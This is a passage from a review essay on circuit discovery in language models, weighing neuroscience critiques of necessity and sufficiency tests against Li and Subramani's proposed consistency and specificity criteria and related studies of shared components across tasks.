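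Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that different circuits can produce the same behaviour and that one circuit can contribute to several behaviours. We can therefore know which neurons start or stop a behaviour without knowing what procedure the brain follows. We may not even know enough to program a robot to do the same thing. They conclude that researchers should first analyse the behaviour, then form a hypothesis about the procedure, and only then look for the neurons that carry it out.

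Krakauer and colleagues' best example is the barn owl, which locates sounds in the dark by comparing when they reach each ear. In 1948 Jeffress proposed an algorithm for this. The signal from each ear passes through a series of delays, and detectors respond when the two signals arrive together. The detector that responds indicates the sound's direction. Later researchers searched the owl's brain for the delays and detectors and largely confirmed the proposal. Gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm, which nobody could have inferred from the behaviour alone. The example therefore supports combining research on behaviour with research on the brain, as Krakauer and colleagues recommend.

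Wang and colleagues' account of IOI is close to this ideal because it matches groups of heads to the steps of a procedure. A list of edges from an automated search is not close to it, however faithful the circuit is. Krakauer and colleagues would probably regard "this circuit underlies the behaviour" as a restatement of the causal result, since they list "underlies" among the verbs that neuroscientists use in place of an explanation.

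Anderson and Sternberg leave open what counts as understanding, but they defend tests of necessity and sufficiency as "a critical first step, not a solution". Complex systems contain many activities that accompany a process without causing it. Cancer researchers spent decades studying changes in cell membranes and internal structure before genetic tests let them identify the genes that cause tumours. Body-clock researchers likewise spent years on genes and proteins that merely followed the clock's rhythm. The tests help researchers avoid such detours. This defence is compatible with most of what Gomez-Marin and Krakauer and colleagues say, because a test can show where to look without showing how the system works.

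Grace Lindsay further objects, in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*, that any complex behaviour needs many conditions that are sufficient only jointly. A brainstem structure that is "sufficient" for a mouse's cries still depends on working lungs and vocal cords, and on the state of the brain regions between it and the muscles. Researchers rarely measure that state, so a slightly different experiment may lead to a different conclusion about the same neurons. Lindsay would keep the experiments but use them to build a model of how the whole system produces the behaviour, including the conditions under which each part has its effect.

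### Breaking a microprocessor

This dispute is hard to settle by studying brains because nobody knows the right answer in advance. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, and treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours.

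They disabled each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn by forcing it to stay on. They counted a game as broken if the system then failed to draw its first frame, so the experiment tested only whether the games would start. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors broke all three games. Another 200 transistors each broke two games when disabled, and 186 broke only one. Disabling any of the rest, a little under half, broke none of the games.

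Each of the 186 transistors appears to be specific to one game. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors belong to simple parts such as adders, which any program can use. A transistor may matter to only one of the three games because of the operations that game performs as it starts, and a fourth game might need it too.

Better access would not have solved the problem, because the chip is deterministic and the researchers could already record and alter every transistor, advantages that neuroscientists lack. However, they tested only whether single transistors were necessary, so the experiment does not show that a larger circuit that was both necessary and sufficient would be equally uninformative. They suggest that if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation at every step, the same experiment could have shown which transistors perform it. Language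 model researchers can come closer to this condition than neuroscientists can, because they write their own prompts, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI.

### Stability and specificity

Woodward (2010), in *Causation in Biology*, asks how causal relations differ from one another, whereas philosophers have often looked for criteria that separate causal relations from mere correlations. In Woodward's framework, C causes E if intervening on C would change E in at least some circumstances. This condition is easy to meet, and some relations that meet it are much more useful than others.

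One difference is stability, the extent to which a relation survives changes in background conditions. The Brains Blog's *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* describes a hypothetical society that denies education to people with dark skin. Genes for dark skin make a difference to whether someone there can read, but they would not if the discrimination stopped. A circuit's effect is unstable if it depends on the wording of the prompt. Li and Subramani look for a related property, consistency, where the background condition is the individual example.

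Woodward also distinguishes two kinds of specificity. The first concerns how finely a cause controls its effect. Let $F$ be the function that gives the state of the effect for each state of the cause. Control is most specific when

$$F(x_1) = F(x_2) \text{ only if } x_1 = x_2, \quad \text{and every state } y \text{ of the effect equals } F(x) \text{ for some } x$$

so that each state of the effect has exactly one setting of the cause that produces it. The order of bases in a stretch of DNA comes close, because it largely determines the order of bases in the RNA copied from it. A switch with two positions cannot control an effect with many states in this way. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, explores Woodward's suggestion that this idea can clarify the difference between petrol and accelerators. A protein that triggers the growth of a whole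 body part, for instance, may only permit it.

The second kind of specificity is the ideal of one cause with one effect. A gene that causes a general intellectual disability may also leave a person unable to speak, but that is only one of its many effects. Li and Subramani use specificity in this second sense, because they ask how much ablating a task's circuit damages other tasks. An ordinary ablation test measures neither kind, because it compares only two states of the circuit, intact and ablated, and usually scores only one task.

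A less specific cause can be a better target for intervention. Smoking has many effects, almost all of them harmful, which gives us more reason to prevent it. Whether a circuit's other effects matter likewise depends on what someone wants to do with the circuit.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects the mind, have a classical test for the second kind of specificity, called double dissociation. Bullinaria (2005) explains in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that a patient who performs much better on one task than on another shows a single dissociation. This may only mean that the second task is harder. If another patient shows the opposite pattern, the two form a double dissociation, which difficulty alone cannot easily explain.

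The standard example comes from reading. One patient, KT, could read every regular and made-up word but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint". Another, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many researchers concluded that the brain has two routes for reading, one that applies rules and one that looks up whole words.

Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* recommends the same test for circuits. Researchers would ablate the IOI circuit and measure performance on Greater-Than, then ablate the Greater-Than circuit and measure performance on IOI. With more circuits, they would record the effects in a table with a row for each circuit and a column for each task. If the circuits are specific, the large effects will lie on the diagonal.

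In the toy network, ablating {A, B} stops only task 1 and ablating {D} stops only task 2, a perfect double dissociation. But neither set is sufficient for its task, because both tasks also need C. The sufficient circuits, {A, C} and {C, D}, show no dissociation, because ablating either one removes C and stops both tasks. Testing for double dissociation can therefore miss components that two tasks share, even when it identifies components that distinguish them.

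A double dissociation can also mislead. Suppose one patient scores 90% on task 1 and 70% on task 2, while another scores 30% and 40%. Each patient does better on a different task, but the first outscores the second on both. Both tasks might depend on a single resource, with mild damage hurting task 2 more and severe damage hurting task 1 more. Researchers can rule this out only if each patient outscores the other on one of the tasks.

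Two tasks can show a double dissociation even if they may not have separate machinery. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, damaged an artificial neural network that read words and found that some damage mainly affected abstract words and other damage mainly concrete ones. The network had no separate module for either. Bullinaria attributes much of the apparent conflict with earlier work to terminology, but also finds that damage spread across a whole network can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones. Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot serve as a general proof of separate modules, although dissociations can still rule out theories that fail to reproduce them. The same caution applies to the microprocessor. If disabling one transistor breaks only *Donkey Kong* and disabling another breaks only *Space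 Invaders*, the two form a double dissociation, but neither transistor is specialised for a game.

### Which arguments apply to networks

Lindsay's complaint about unmeasured conditions mostly does not apply to a network. Researchers can record every activation on a given prompt, reset any of them exactly and repeat the run. They can also ablate everything outside a circuit, which brings "sufficient" closer to its literal meaning. They cannot check every prompt, so a result still depends on the inputs they chose. They can resolve the ambiguity about groups by ablating members separately, but there are soon too many combinations to test, as there are when testing completeness.

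Brains also differ from ablated models in having time to recover. Anderson and Sternberg note that animals may take days or weeks to recover from surgery, which gives the brain time to compensate. Temporarily silencing a region can therefore have effects that destroying it does not. Mechanistic Validity wrongly describes brains as unable to adapt to such damage, but correctly observes that an ablated model gets no chance to retrain. The loss in performance may therefore exaggerate how irreplaceable a unit is. Self-repair has the opposite effect, since backup heads can take over within a single run. Mechanistic Validity proposes a complementary test, which is to train the model until it loses the behaviour and then check whether the supposed circuit has changed.

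Anderson and Sternberg also mention a concern that perturbing a brain may alter it in unnatural ways. Exact control over a neural network does not solve this problem and may make it worse, because researchers can set the network's activations to any values they like. It also does not answer Gomez-Marin's objection, because a complete record of what happens after each intervention still does not explain how the model performs the task.

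The worry about trivial roles carries over most directly to model circuits. Cutting a factory's power line stops production, but the line is not part of any particular manufacturing process. Mechanistic Validity compares the power line to the residual stream at the first layer, which every computation in the model needs. Ablating the stream there would damage performance on indirect object identification (IOI), and measuring IOI alone could not distinguish it from a part that handles names.

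## Consistency and specificity as missing criteria

A set of components can be necessary for a task simply because the model needs it for everything. Li and Subramani tested how often this is true of the circuits that automated methods find. They also compared the circuits found on single examples of a task, because an average over many prompts does not show whether the model uses the same parts on each one. Their argument has three premises:

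1. A circuit describes how a model performs a task only if most of its units recur from one example to the next. If the units change with every example, a single circuit for the whole task is mostly noise.
2. A circuit explains a particular task only if it differs from the circuits of unrelated tasks. One that turns up for every task reveals little about any of them.
3. The tests of necessity and sufficiency detect neither fault.

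If the premises are right, a circuit can pass the tests for necessity and sufficiency and still not explain how the model performs the task. Li and Subramani call the property in the first premise consistency and the one in the second specificity. Even the stricter tests by Shi and colleagues don't check for either property.

In the toy network, {A, C} passes both tests for task 1 although it is not specific to that task. Only an experiment can show whether real circuits are like this.

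### Six tasks and five models

Li and Subramani chose six short tasks, including three multiple-choice tasks that the model answers with a letter. Each example has a corrupted version with a different answer.

| Task | What the model has to do | Corrupted version | Accuracy of the intact models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two two-digit numbers | A different sum | 80–100% |
| Boolean Logic | Evaluate an expression such as "true and (false or true)" | One changed element that flips the answer | 57–88% |
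| IOI | Name the person who receives something | The two names swap roles | 100% |
| CopyColors MCQA | Read which object has which colour, then choose the right colour | The options in another order | 98–100% |
| ARC Easy | Answer school science questions | The options in another order | 82–94% |
| ARC Challenge | Answer harder science questions | The options in another order | 57–84% |

The main experiments used Qwen3 4B and both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. For each task, they used 1,000 examples to find circuits and another 200 to measure the effects of ablation.

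The researchers first found a separate circuit for each of the 1,000 examples. They scored every unit with an attribution method, either EAP-IG or RelP, and kept the top 10%, though they also tried sizes from 1% to 30%. They ran each method once with components as the units and once with neurons. At 10%, a circuit for one example in Gemma 2 2B has 24 components or about 24,000 neurons.

### From single examples to a task circuit

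To get one circuit for the whole task, Li and Subramani kept the units that recur. If $C_i$ is the circuit for example $i$ and $n$ is the number of examples, the task circuit at consensus threshold $P$ is

$$S_P = \left\{ c : \frac{\text{number of circuits } C_i \text{ that contain } c}{n} \ge P \right\}$$

At a threshold of 50%, the task circuit contains every unit that appears in at least half of the per-example circuits. Reuse@P then measures consistency. It is the average share of a per-example circuit that the task circuit covers:

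$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Suppose that a task has four examples and each circuit contains three units, which we can number.

| Example | Its circuit | Share covered at P = 50% | Share covered at P = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2, 3} | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | {1, 2, 4} | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | {1, 2, 5} | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | {1, 3, 6} | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Units 1, 2 and 3 each appear in at least two of the four circuits, so they form the task circuit at the 50% threshold, and Reuse@50 is 75%. Only unit 1 appears in all four, so Reuse@100 is 33%. The main results use the 50% threshold because hardly any neurons meet a stricter one.

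The test of necessity sets the task circuit's activations to zero and measures accuracy. Removing any large set of units is likely to do some damage, so the researchers compared the result with a control. This was a random set of units from outside the circuit, with the same number of units and the same mix of attention heads and MLP blocks. Their formula is

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{control ablated}} - \text{acc}_{\text{circuit ablated}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{intact}}}$$

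If a model scores 80% when intact, 70% without the random control set and 30% without the circuit, necessity is (70 − 30)/80 = 0.5. A value of 0 means that removing the circuit lowers the score by the same amount as removing the control set.

To measure specificity, they ablated each task's circuit and tested the model on all six tasks. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task A after ablating the circuit for task B. The specificity gap for task A is the drop caused by its own circuit minus the average drop caused by the other five:

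$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5} \sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

If ablating the Addition circuit lowers accuracy on Addition by 60 points, and ablating the five other circuits lowers it by 45, 50, 55, 60 and 65 points, an average of 55, then the gap between the Addition circuit and the others is 5 points. Because the gap compares different ablations on the same task, it avoids the main weakness of a single dissociation, which is that a circuit can look specific merely because its task is easily disrupted.

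Another measure, the Jaccard index, compares the membership of two circuits by dividing the number of units they share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 10 units each, with 6 in common, have an index of 6/14, or 0.43.

### Consistent components and specific neurons

The results differ sharply between components and neurons.

| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
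|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Reuse@50 | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Most of the components in one example's circuit recur in the circuits for other examples of the same task, but ablating another task's circuit does nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own. When circuits are made of neurons instead, ablating the task's own circuit does much more damage than ablating another task's, but the recurring neurons make up only a small part of each example's circuit. Li and Subramani conclude that components are too coarse to isolate what is particular to a task, and that neurons are too fine to describe the task as a whole.

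The overlap between circuits helps explain the difference in specificity. Under EAP-IG, the component circuits of two different tasks have an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Neuron circuits hardly overlap, except those for ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, two tasks with the same kind of question.

These results do not seem to depend on using zero as the replacement value. When the researchers replaced activations with their averages over corrupted inputs, the specificity gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons. Average necessity changed by at most 0.05.

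In Li and Subramani's test on Gemma 2 2B, learned features did not combine the strengths of components and neurons, even though each feature is supposed to represent one concept. The features came from sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained. Under EAP-IG, the feature circuits had an average Reuse@50 of 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model and at least 91% on every task for components. Ablating a task's own feature circuit removed 28.3% more of the task's original accuracy than ablating another task's, almost the same as for neurons (29.7%).

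The feature circuits had about a tenth as many units as the neuron circuits but shared their weakness. Using autoencoders with four times as many features did not increase reuse on the three tasks the researchers checked. The evidence comes from only one model. At one layer, the autoencoders also missed about half of the variation in the activations, and ablating features did not affect that part.

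### IOI, Addition and Boolean Logic

Three tasks depart from the general pattern. On IOI, ablating the neuron circuit had no effect on accuracy. This is less surprising if the choice of name depends mainly on attention heads, as in the circuit Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, because the neuron circuits contained no heads.

Another reason comes from the feature experiment in Gemma 2 2B, where 256 features recurred in at least half of the IOI examples. Ablating all 256 left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the top 10% of features for each example separately made the correct name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani infer that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that identify the right person vary with the example.

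The consensus threshold can exclude important features. For example, a feature that represents "Mary" can matter only in sentences that mention Mary, so the threshold will exclude it if fewer than half of the sentences do. The model could follow the same procedure on every sentence, with different features representing different names, and still get a low score for reuse.

Addition is the clearest exception to the finding that components are not specific. The researchers split each pair of component circuits into a shared part and the parts exclusive to each task, using the strictest threshold of 100%, and ablated each part separately. For most tasks, ablating the shared part did the most damage, and ablating the part exclusive to a task hurt the other tasks at least as much as that task. But ablating the part exclusive to Addition removed 95% of accuracy on Addition and only 25% on the other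 tasks. Addition's circuit was also specific in most models when the researchers kept only the top 1% of components. Whole MLP blocks and heads are therefore sometimes fine-grained enough to distinguish one task from another.

For the other tasks, Li and Subramani suggest that the exclusive parts are either errors of the attribution method or relevant parts that cannot support the task alone. Self-repair is another possible explanation. In the toy network, the circuits {A, C} and {C, D} share C, so only A is exclusive to task 1, and ablating A has no effect because B takes over.

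On Boolean Logic, component circuits were consistent but had low necessity. The models' accuracy may have been too close to chance to fall much. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%, and Gemma 2 2B scored 51% on the test examples. The formula for necessity does not subtract chance accuracy, so a low value on this task is weak evidence that the circuit is wrong.

### Circuits made mostly of MLP blocks

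The high reuse and low specificity of component circuits may have the same cause. EAP-IG gives very high scores to MLP blocks, which make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the average task circuit in the two Gemma models. If a method selects nearly the same blocks for any text, its circuits will be consistent within each task and overlap between tasks.

Some of this overlap is unavoidable because the circuits are so large. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit for one example contains 24 of them. Any two circuits of that size must share at least 22 blocks, so their Jaccard index is at least 22/26, or about 0.85, whatever the tasks are.

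Large circuits also make the specificity gap hard to interpret. A model that has lost almost all its MLP blocks may be unable to do anything. If ablating each of the six circuits reduces accuracy on a task to zero, the task's gap is also zero, even if some parts of the circuits serve only that task. Circuits half as large also had gaps close to zero in most cases, but in Gemma 2 2B these would still have contained up to 12 of the 26 blocks. Ablating the shared and exclusive parts separately gives better evidence that components are unspecific, because these sets are smaller and need not disable the whole model.

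The control for necessity has a related flaw. It is supposed to contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, all from outside the circuit, which is impossible if the circuit contains more than half of the model's MLP blocks. The sizes and proportions that Li and Subramani report imply that all 30 EAP-IG component circuits contain more than half. The Addition circuit in Llama 3.2 3B, for example, contains all 28, which leaves none for the control. The average necessity of 0.56 may therefore be partly due to MLP blocks mattering more than attention heads, rather than to the method choosing the right blocks.

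RelP selects fewer MLP blocks in the Gemma models, so a properly matched control is possible there. With that control, average necessity was only 0.11 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.08 in the instruction-tuned version. Ablating the circuit did little more damage than ablating a matched random set, although this could also be because ablating the random set was enough to disable the model. The specificity gaps in these two models were 13.1 and 13.7 points, while those in the other three were between −1.0 and 1.1. The average gap of 5.4 points therefore reflects moderate specificity in two models and none in the other three.

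These problems don't affect the neuron circuits in the same way, because a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons from which to draw a control. But the neuron circuits vary greatly in size. In Gemma 2 2B under EAP-IG, the task circuit has about 170 neurons for ARC Challenge and about 6,900 for CopyColors MCQA. Ablating a larger circuit might damage any task more, which could inflate the gap for CopyColors. The same effect would shrink the gap for ARC Challenge, yet ablating its small circuit still damaged that task more than ablating the other circuits did on average. The evidence that neuron circuits are specific is therefore stronger than the evidence that component circuits are not.

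### What low reuse means

Neuron circuits can have low reuse across examples and still share neurons that the model needs for the task. In Gemma 2 2B, about 850 neurons appeared in the circuits of at least half of the Addition examples. They make up less than 0.4% of the model's neurons, yet ablating them removed all of its accuracy on Addition. Reuse was still only about 4%, because each example's circuit contained about 24,000 neurons and the 850 could make up only a small part of it.

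The result thus depends on how many neurons researchers count as part of a circuit. Suppose a task needs only 200 neurons, about as many as verb agreement needed in the experiment by Arora and colleagues, and all 200 recur in every example. If each example's circuit contains 24,000 neurons, the other 23,800 may be mostly noise, and reuse could be below 1% even though the needed neurons always recur. Li and Subramani found that neurons recur much less than components at every circuit size they tried, but their smallest neuron circuits, at 1% of the model, still had more than 2,000 neurons.

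A fairer test would first find the smallest set of neurons that reproduces the behaviour on each example, then compare those sets. The results might differ between IOI and Addition, because the neurons that recur on Addition are clearly important for the task, whereas the features that recur on IOI appear dispensable.

High reuse can mislead as well, because a component may do different things on different examples. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. For every attention head in the circuit, its method identifies which signals from earlier components caused the head to attend where it did. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, divided by which of the two names came first. One name mover head was important in both clusters but received very different signals in each. When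 the recipient's name came second, earlier heads marked it as the second item in a pair. When the recipient's name came first, the name mover head relied on more general cues about the structure of the sentence.

A count of recurring components would miss this difference. The difference also shows that variation between examples isn't always noise, since Franco and colleagues could relate it to the order of the names. In Pythia 160M, the circuits clustered by the wording of the prompt instead.

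These findings weaken the first premise. If a model solves different examples in different ways, an accurate explanation has to include those differences. Low consistency would then be a fact about the model, not a defect in the circuit. Sun, in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, treats consistency as a property of the model that can help predict how well it generalises. Li and Subramani likewise ask whether high reuse on one task could predict performance on related tasks.

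Their only evidence about training is inconclusive. They measured reuse in OLMo-2-1B at ten points during training, using a strict threshold of 95%. Reuse was between 44% and 67% in the early stages, then fell substantially. In the final stage, the model's accuracy on CopyColors MCQA rose from 38% to 98%, and reuse on that task rose to about 30%. But for most of training the model was close to guessing on several tasks, so there was little performance for a consistent circuit to explain.

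A weaker premise survives these objections. Anyone who uses one circuit to explain a whole task should show that it applies to individual examples, or state which examples it covers. Finding the same units in every circuit is one way to show this, but circuits with different units can do the same job, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found when they varied how common the words in a prompt were.

### Two methods, two sets of circuits

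Both attribution methods show the same contrast between components and neurons, but they select largely different units for a circuit. For the same task and model, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP have an average Jaccard index of 0.23, less than half the 0.56 that Li and Subramani found between the EAP-IG circuits of different tasks. Changing the method therefore alters a component circuit more than changing the task does. For neurons, the overlap between methods is 0.16.

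Part of the disagreement may come from where each method takes its measurements. Li and Subramani applied RelP at the corrupted input only, whereas EAP-IG uses several points. A unit's effect could be large at one point and small at another. EAP-IG also favours MLP blocks much more strongly in the Gemma models.

The general pattern is the same across methods, which suggests that the contrast does not depend on one method's peculiarities. But if two methods select mostly different components, at least one of them is likely to be missing components that matter or including ones that do not. A finding that "the circuit" for a task is unspecific may then reflect which components the method selected more than how the model performs the task. This is a particular concern for RelP because the components it selects have low necessity, and a set of components that matters no more than a random set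 cannot show whether the real mechanism is specific.

### Adding a test of sufficiency

Li and Subramani discuss both standard criteria but measure only necessity. They never ran a circuit alone to see whether it could perform the task. This omission is significant because necessity is often the easier test to pass. *Query Circuits* (2025) compared several methods for finding the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question. The methods differed clearly in how well their circuits reproduced the model's behaviour, but when the circuits were ablated, performance fell to about the same low level for every method. Losing one essential part can be enough to break a model, so this drop does not show that a method found the rest of the mechanism.

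It is also unclear whether Li and Subramani's circuits would be sufficient, because they selected the highest-scoring units without adjusting the selection until it reproduced the behaviour. On a sequence-copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that edge sets chosen by EAP-IG recovered only 2–15% of the accuracy of Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. The researchers point out that EAP-IG ranks each edge separately, so the highest-ranked edges may not connect into a working path.

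Other results are more favourable to attribution methods. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) used EAP-IG to select 5% of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B, and the resulting circuit recovered 92% of the model's logit difference on addition. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP to find neuron circuits in Pythia 70M that were more faithful than those found with integrated gradients. Sets of high-scoring units can therefore be sufficient, depending on the task, the model and the measure.

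Rai and colleagues' experiment also tests the third premise directly. They looked for circuits behind addition and behind entity binding, where the model reads which object is in which box and must then name the object in one of them. They then mixed the two tasks in equal parts and searched for a single circuit. The table shows how faithful each circuit was, where 1 means it matched the full model and 0 means it did no better than an empty circuit.

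| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was at least as faithful on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. About 28% of its edges appeared in both single-task circuits and 70% in only one, so it was mostly a combination of two mechanisms. A researcher who saw only the high scores would have had no reason to suspect this. As the third premise predicts, a high sufficiency score therefore does not show that a model handles all the examples in a dataset in the same way. The same problem can arise within one task, since Rai and colleagues also found that a circuit for one version of a task often fails on another.

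The first two rows differ from Li and Subramani's results on specificity. The circuit for addition was useless for entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding was nearly useless for addition. Some of the difference may be due to the units, because Rai and colleagues selected edges between components and Li and Subramani selected whole components. The studies also ran different tests. Rai and colleagues tested whether one task's circuit can perform another task on its own, while Li and Subramani tested whether removing the circuit damages another task.

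The toy network shows how both results could be true of the same circuit. When {A, C} runs alone, it cannot perform task 2 because D is missing, so it looks specific by this standard. But ablating {A, C} destroys task 2, because that task also requires C. Running a circuit alone on another task tests whether it contains every component that task requires. Ablating the circuit tests whether it contains any of them, which is what someone who plans to switch off a behaviour needs to know.

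Requiring sufficiency would improve Li and Subramani's study by ruling out sets of high-scoring components that cannot perform the task. But it could not make component circuits more specific under ablation, and might make them less specific, because a circuit that has to work alone must include everything the task depends on, even parts that every other task also needs. In the toy network, C is such a part, so no circuit for task 1 can be both sufficient and specific.

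The conflict is likely to arise in real models too. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit relied on MLP blocks outside the circuit, and Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit probably relied on the first MLP block, also outside the circuit. If they had required their circuits to work with everything else ablated, they would have had to add these blocks.

Chang and Bergen propose testing sufficiency by adding a circuit to a small subnetwork whose behaviour researchers already understand, rather than to an empty model, and checking whether the combination performs the task. In the toy network, C could serve as this base, since it scores 0 on both tasks by itself. Adding {A, B} to C produces task 1, and ablating {A, B} from the full network stops task 1 without affecting task 2. {A, B} is therefore sufficient for task 1 relative to C, necessary for it and specific to it.

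Chang and Bergen suggest their bigram subnetwork as a starting point for language models. It has about 10 million parameters in models of various sizes, most of them in MLP blocks, especially the first. But this subnetwork would not include everything that tasks such as IOI share with other tasks. Researchers would have to decide what else to include, and their decision would partly determine which circuits count as specific.

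Li and Subramani's results may also not extend to larger models or longer tasks. None of their models has more than 4 billion parameters, and none of their tasks requires several steps or a long answer. Li and Subramani suggest that a larger model might have enough capacity for circuits that are both stable across examples and distinct between tasks. Rai and colleagues tested models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but they did not measure whether ablating one task's circuit harms performance on the other tasks, so their experiments do not settle this.

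## Whether shared components count against a circuit

A circuit that is also used for other tasks fails Li and Subramani's test of specificity. Several earlier studies treat shared components as a good result, because sharing suggests that a model builds many abilities from a few common steps. To choose between these views, we need to know why tasks share components and what "specific" means.

### Three senses of specificity

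Li and Subramani use "specificity" to describe which tasks suffer when researchers ablate a circuit. Khadka (2026) uses the word differently in *MechRL*. Khadka trained an agent by reinforcement learning to find circuits in GPT-2 small, then replaced each circuit with a random subgraph of the same size. The random subgraphs scored zero on seven behaviours not used in training, so it matters which edges the circuits contain, not just how many. Shi and colleagues' sufficiency test also compares a circuit with random ones. Neither test involves a second task, so a circuit could pass even if all its parts also serve other tasks.

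A circuit is specific in a third sense if its parts carry out steps of the task, such as finding the repeated name in IOI, rather than general processing that the model needs for any text.

The toy network shows that a circuit can be specific in one of these senses but not another. Its four units form six pairs, and only {A, C} and {B, C} can perform task 1 alone. The other four pairs score 0, so {A, C} is specific in Khadka's sense. It is not specific in Li and Subramani's sense, because ablating it also destroys task 2. Whether it is specific in the third sense depends on what C does, which the formulas don't specify. C could be a power supply for both tasks or a step that both procedures include.

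### Reuse as a finding

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) argue that circuits would be of little use if a model handled each task with a separate mechanism, because a complete set of circuits would then be as hard to understand as the model itself. They compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects, in which the model reads a list such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and must name the colour of one object. They used GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 small does poorly on Colored Objects.

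The IOI and Colored Objects circuits contained 32 attention heads between them, and 25 (78%) appeared in both. In each task, some heads detect a repeated word and mover heads copy a word from the prompt to the output. The circuits differ mainly between these two steps. In IOI, inhibition heads reduce the movers' attention to the wrong name, whereas in Colored Objects other heads direct the movers' attention to the object the question is about. The paper also reports that the Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 small shares almost no heads with the IOI circuit in that model, so not every pair of tasks has this much overlap.

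The researchers also tested whether the shared heads work in the same way. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads spread their attention over all three colours. When the researchers forced these heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This rise alone is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the intervention in effect gave the model information about which answers were wrong. Stronger evidence is that the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the IOI circuit.

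However, the inhibition heads slightly harmed performance before the intervention. The experiment shows that the mover heads can respond to inhibition in Colored Objects, but not that the model normally solves the task this way.

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) studies more closely related tasks: continuing a series of numerals, number words or months. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for these three tasks shared several important heads. One of these heads linked months that were in order but not numerals that were out of order in the same prompt, which suggests that it detects sequences.

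The researchers found similar heads in Llama 2 7B and ablated those in each circuit. The model then failed on 96–100% of series with larger steps, such as "2 4 6", and on 92–100% of two-digit additions and subtractions. Ablating random sets of heads caused failures on 4–28% of the series and 20–33% of the arithmetic. The circuits' heads therefore matter for more than counting, but these prompts all involve numbers, so the results do not show whether the model could still do an unrelated task such as IOI.

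In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a small transformer on ten operations that edit strings of symbols, and found a circuit of individual activations for each. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and shifting it by one place overlapped more than most, yet they were worse at each other's tasks than several circuits with less overlap. The circuits for more complex operations, such as repeating a string, could often copy a string too, and they contained most of the small copy circuit.

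Some unions of two circuits could perform tasks that neither circuit could perform alone. For example, the union of the circuits for repeating and reversing a string performed "echo", which repeats only the last symbol, with 78% accuracy. The model might combine reusable parts, or the union might simply contain enough of what echo requires, since it includes more of the model than either circuit and the full model can also perform echo.

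### What overlap cannot show

Li and Subramani object that all three studies treat shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm without ruling out that every task needs those components. This objection is strongest against the overlap figures and Lan and colleagues' ablations, and weaker against Merullo and colleagues, who worked out what the heads do and predicted how later heads would respond to an intervention.

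Two tasks can share a component for at least three reasons, which make different predictions:

| Reason for sharing | Ablating the component on unrelated tasks | Ablating its smaller parts |
|---|---|---|
| Both tasks include the same step | Little damage | The same parts matter for both tasks |
| Every task needs it | Heavy damage | The same parts matter for every task |
| It does a separate job for each task | Damage only to tasks that have a job there | Different parts matter for each task |

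These ablations would still not identify the step. To do that, researchers have to change the component's signal in one task and check whether later components respond as they do in the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a related test within a single copying task. They swapped activations between prompts with common and rare words and found them interchangeable. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, they also tested small transformers that had learned two separate rules and switched between them on a cue. In the six models where ablations had confirmed that the rules used different components, the methods found different circuits and different functions.

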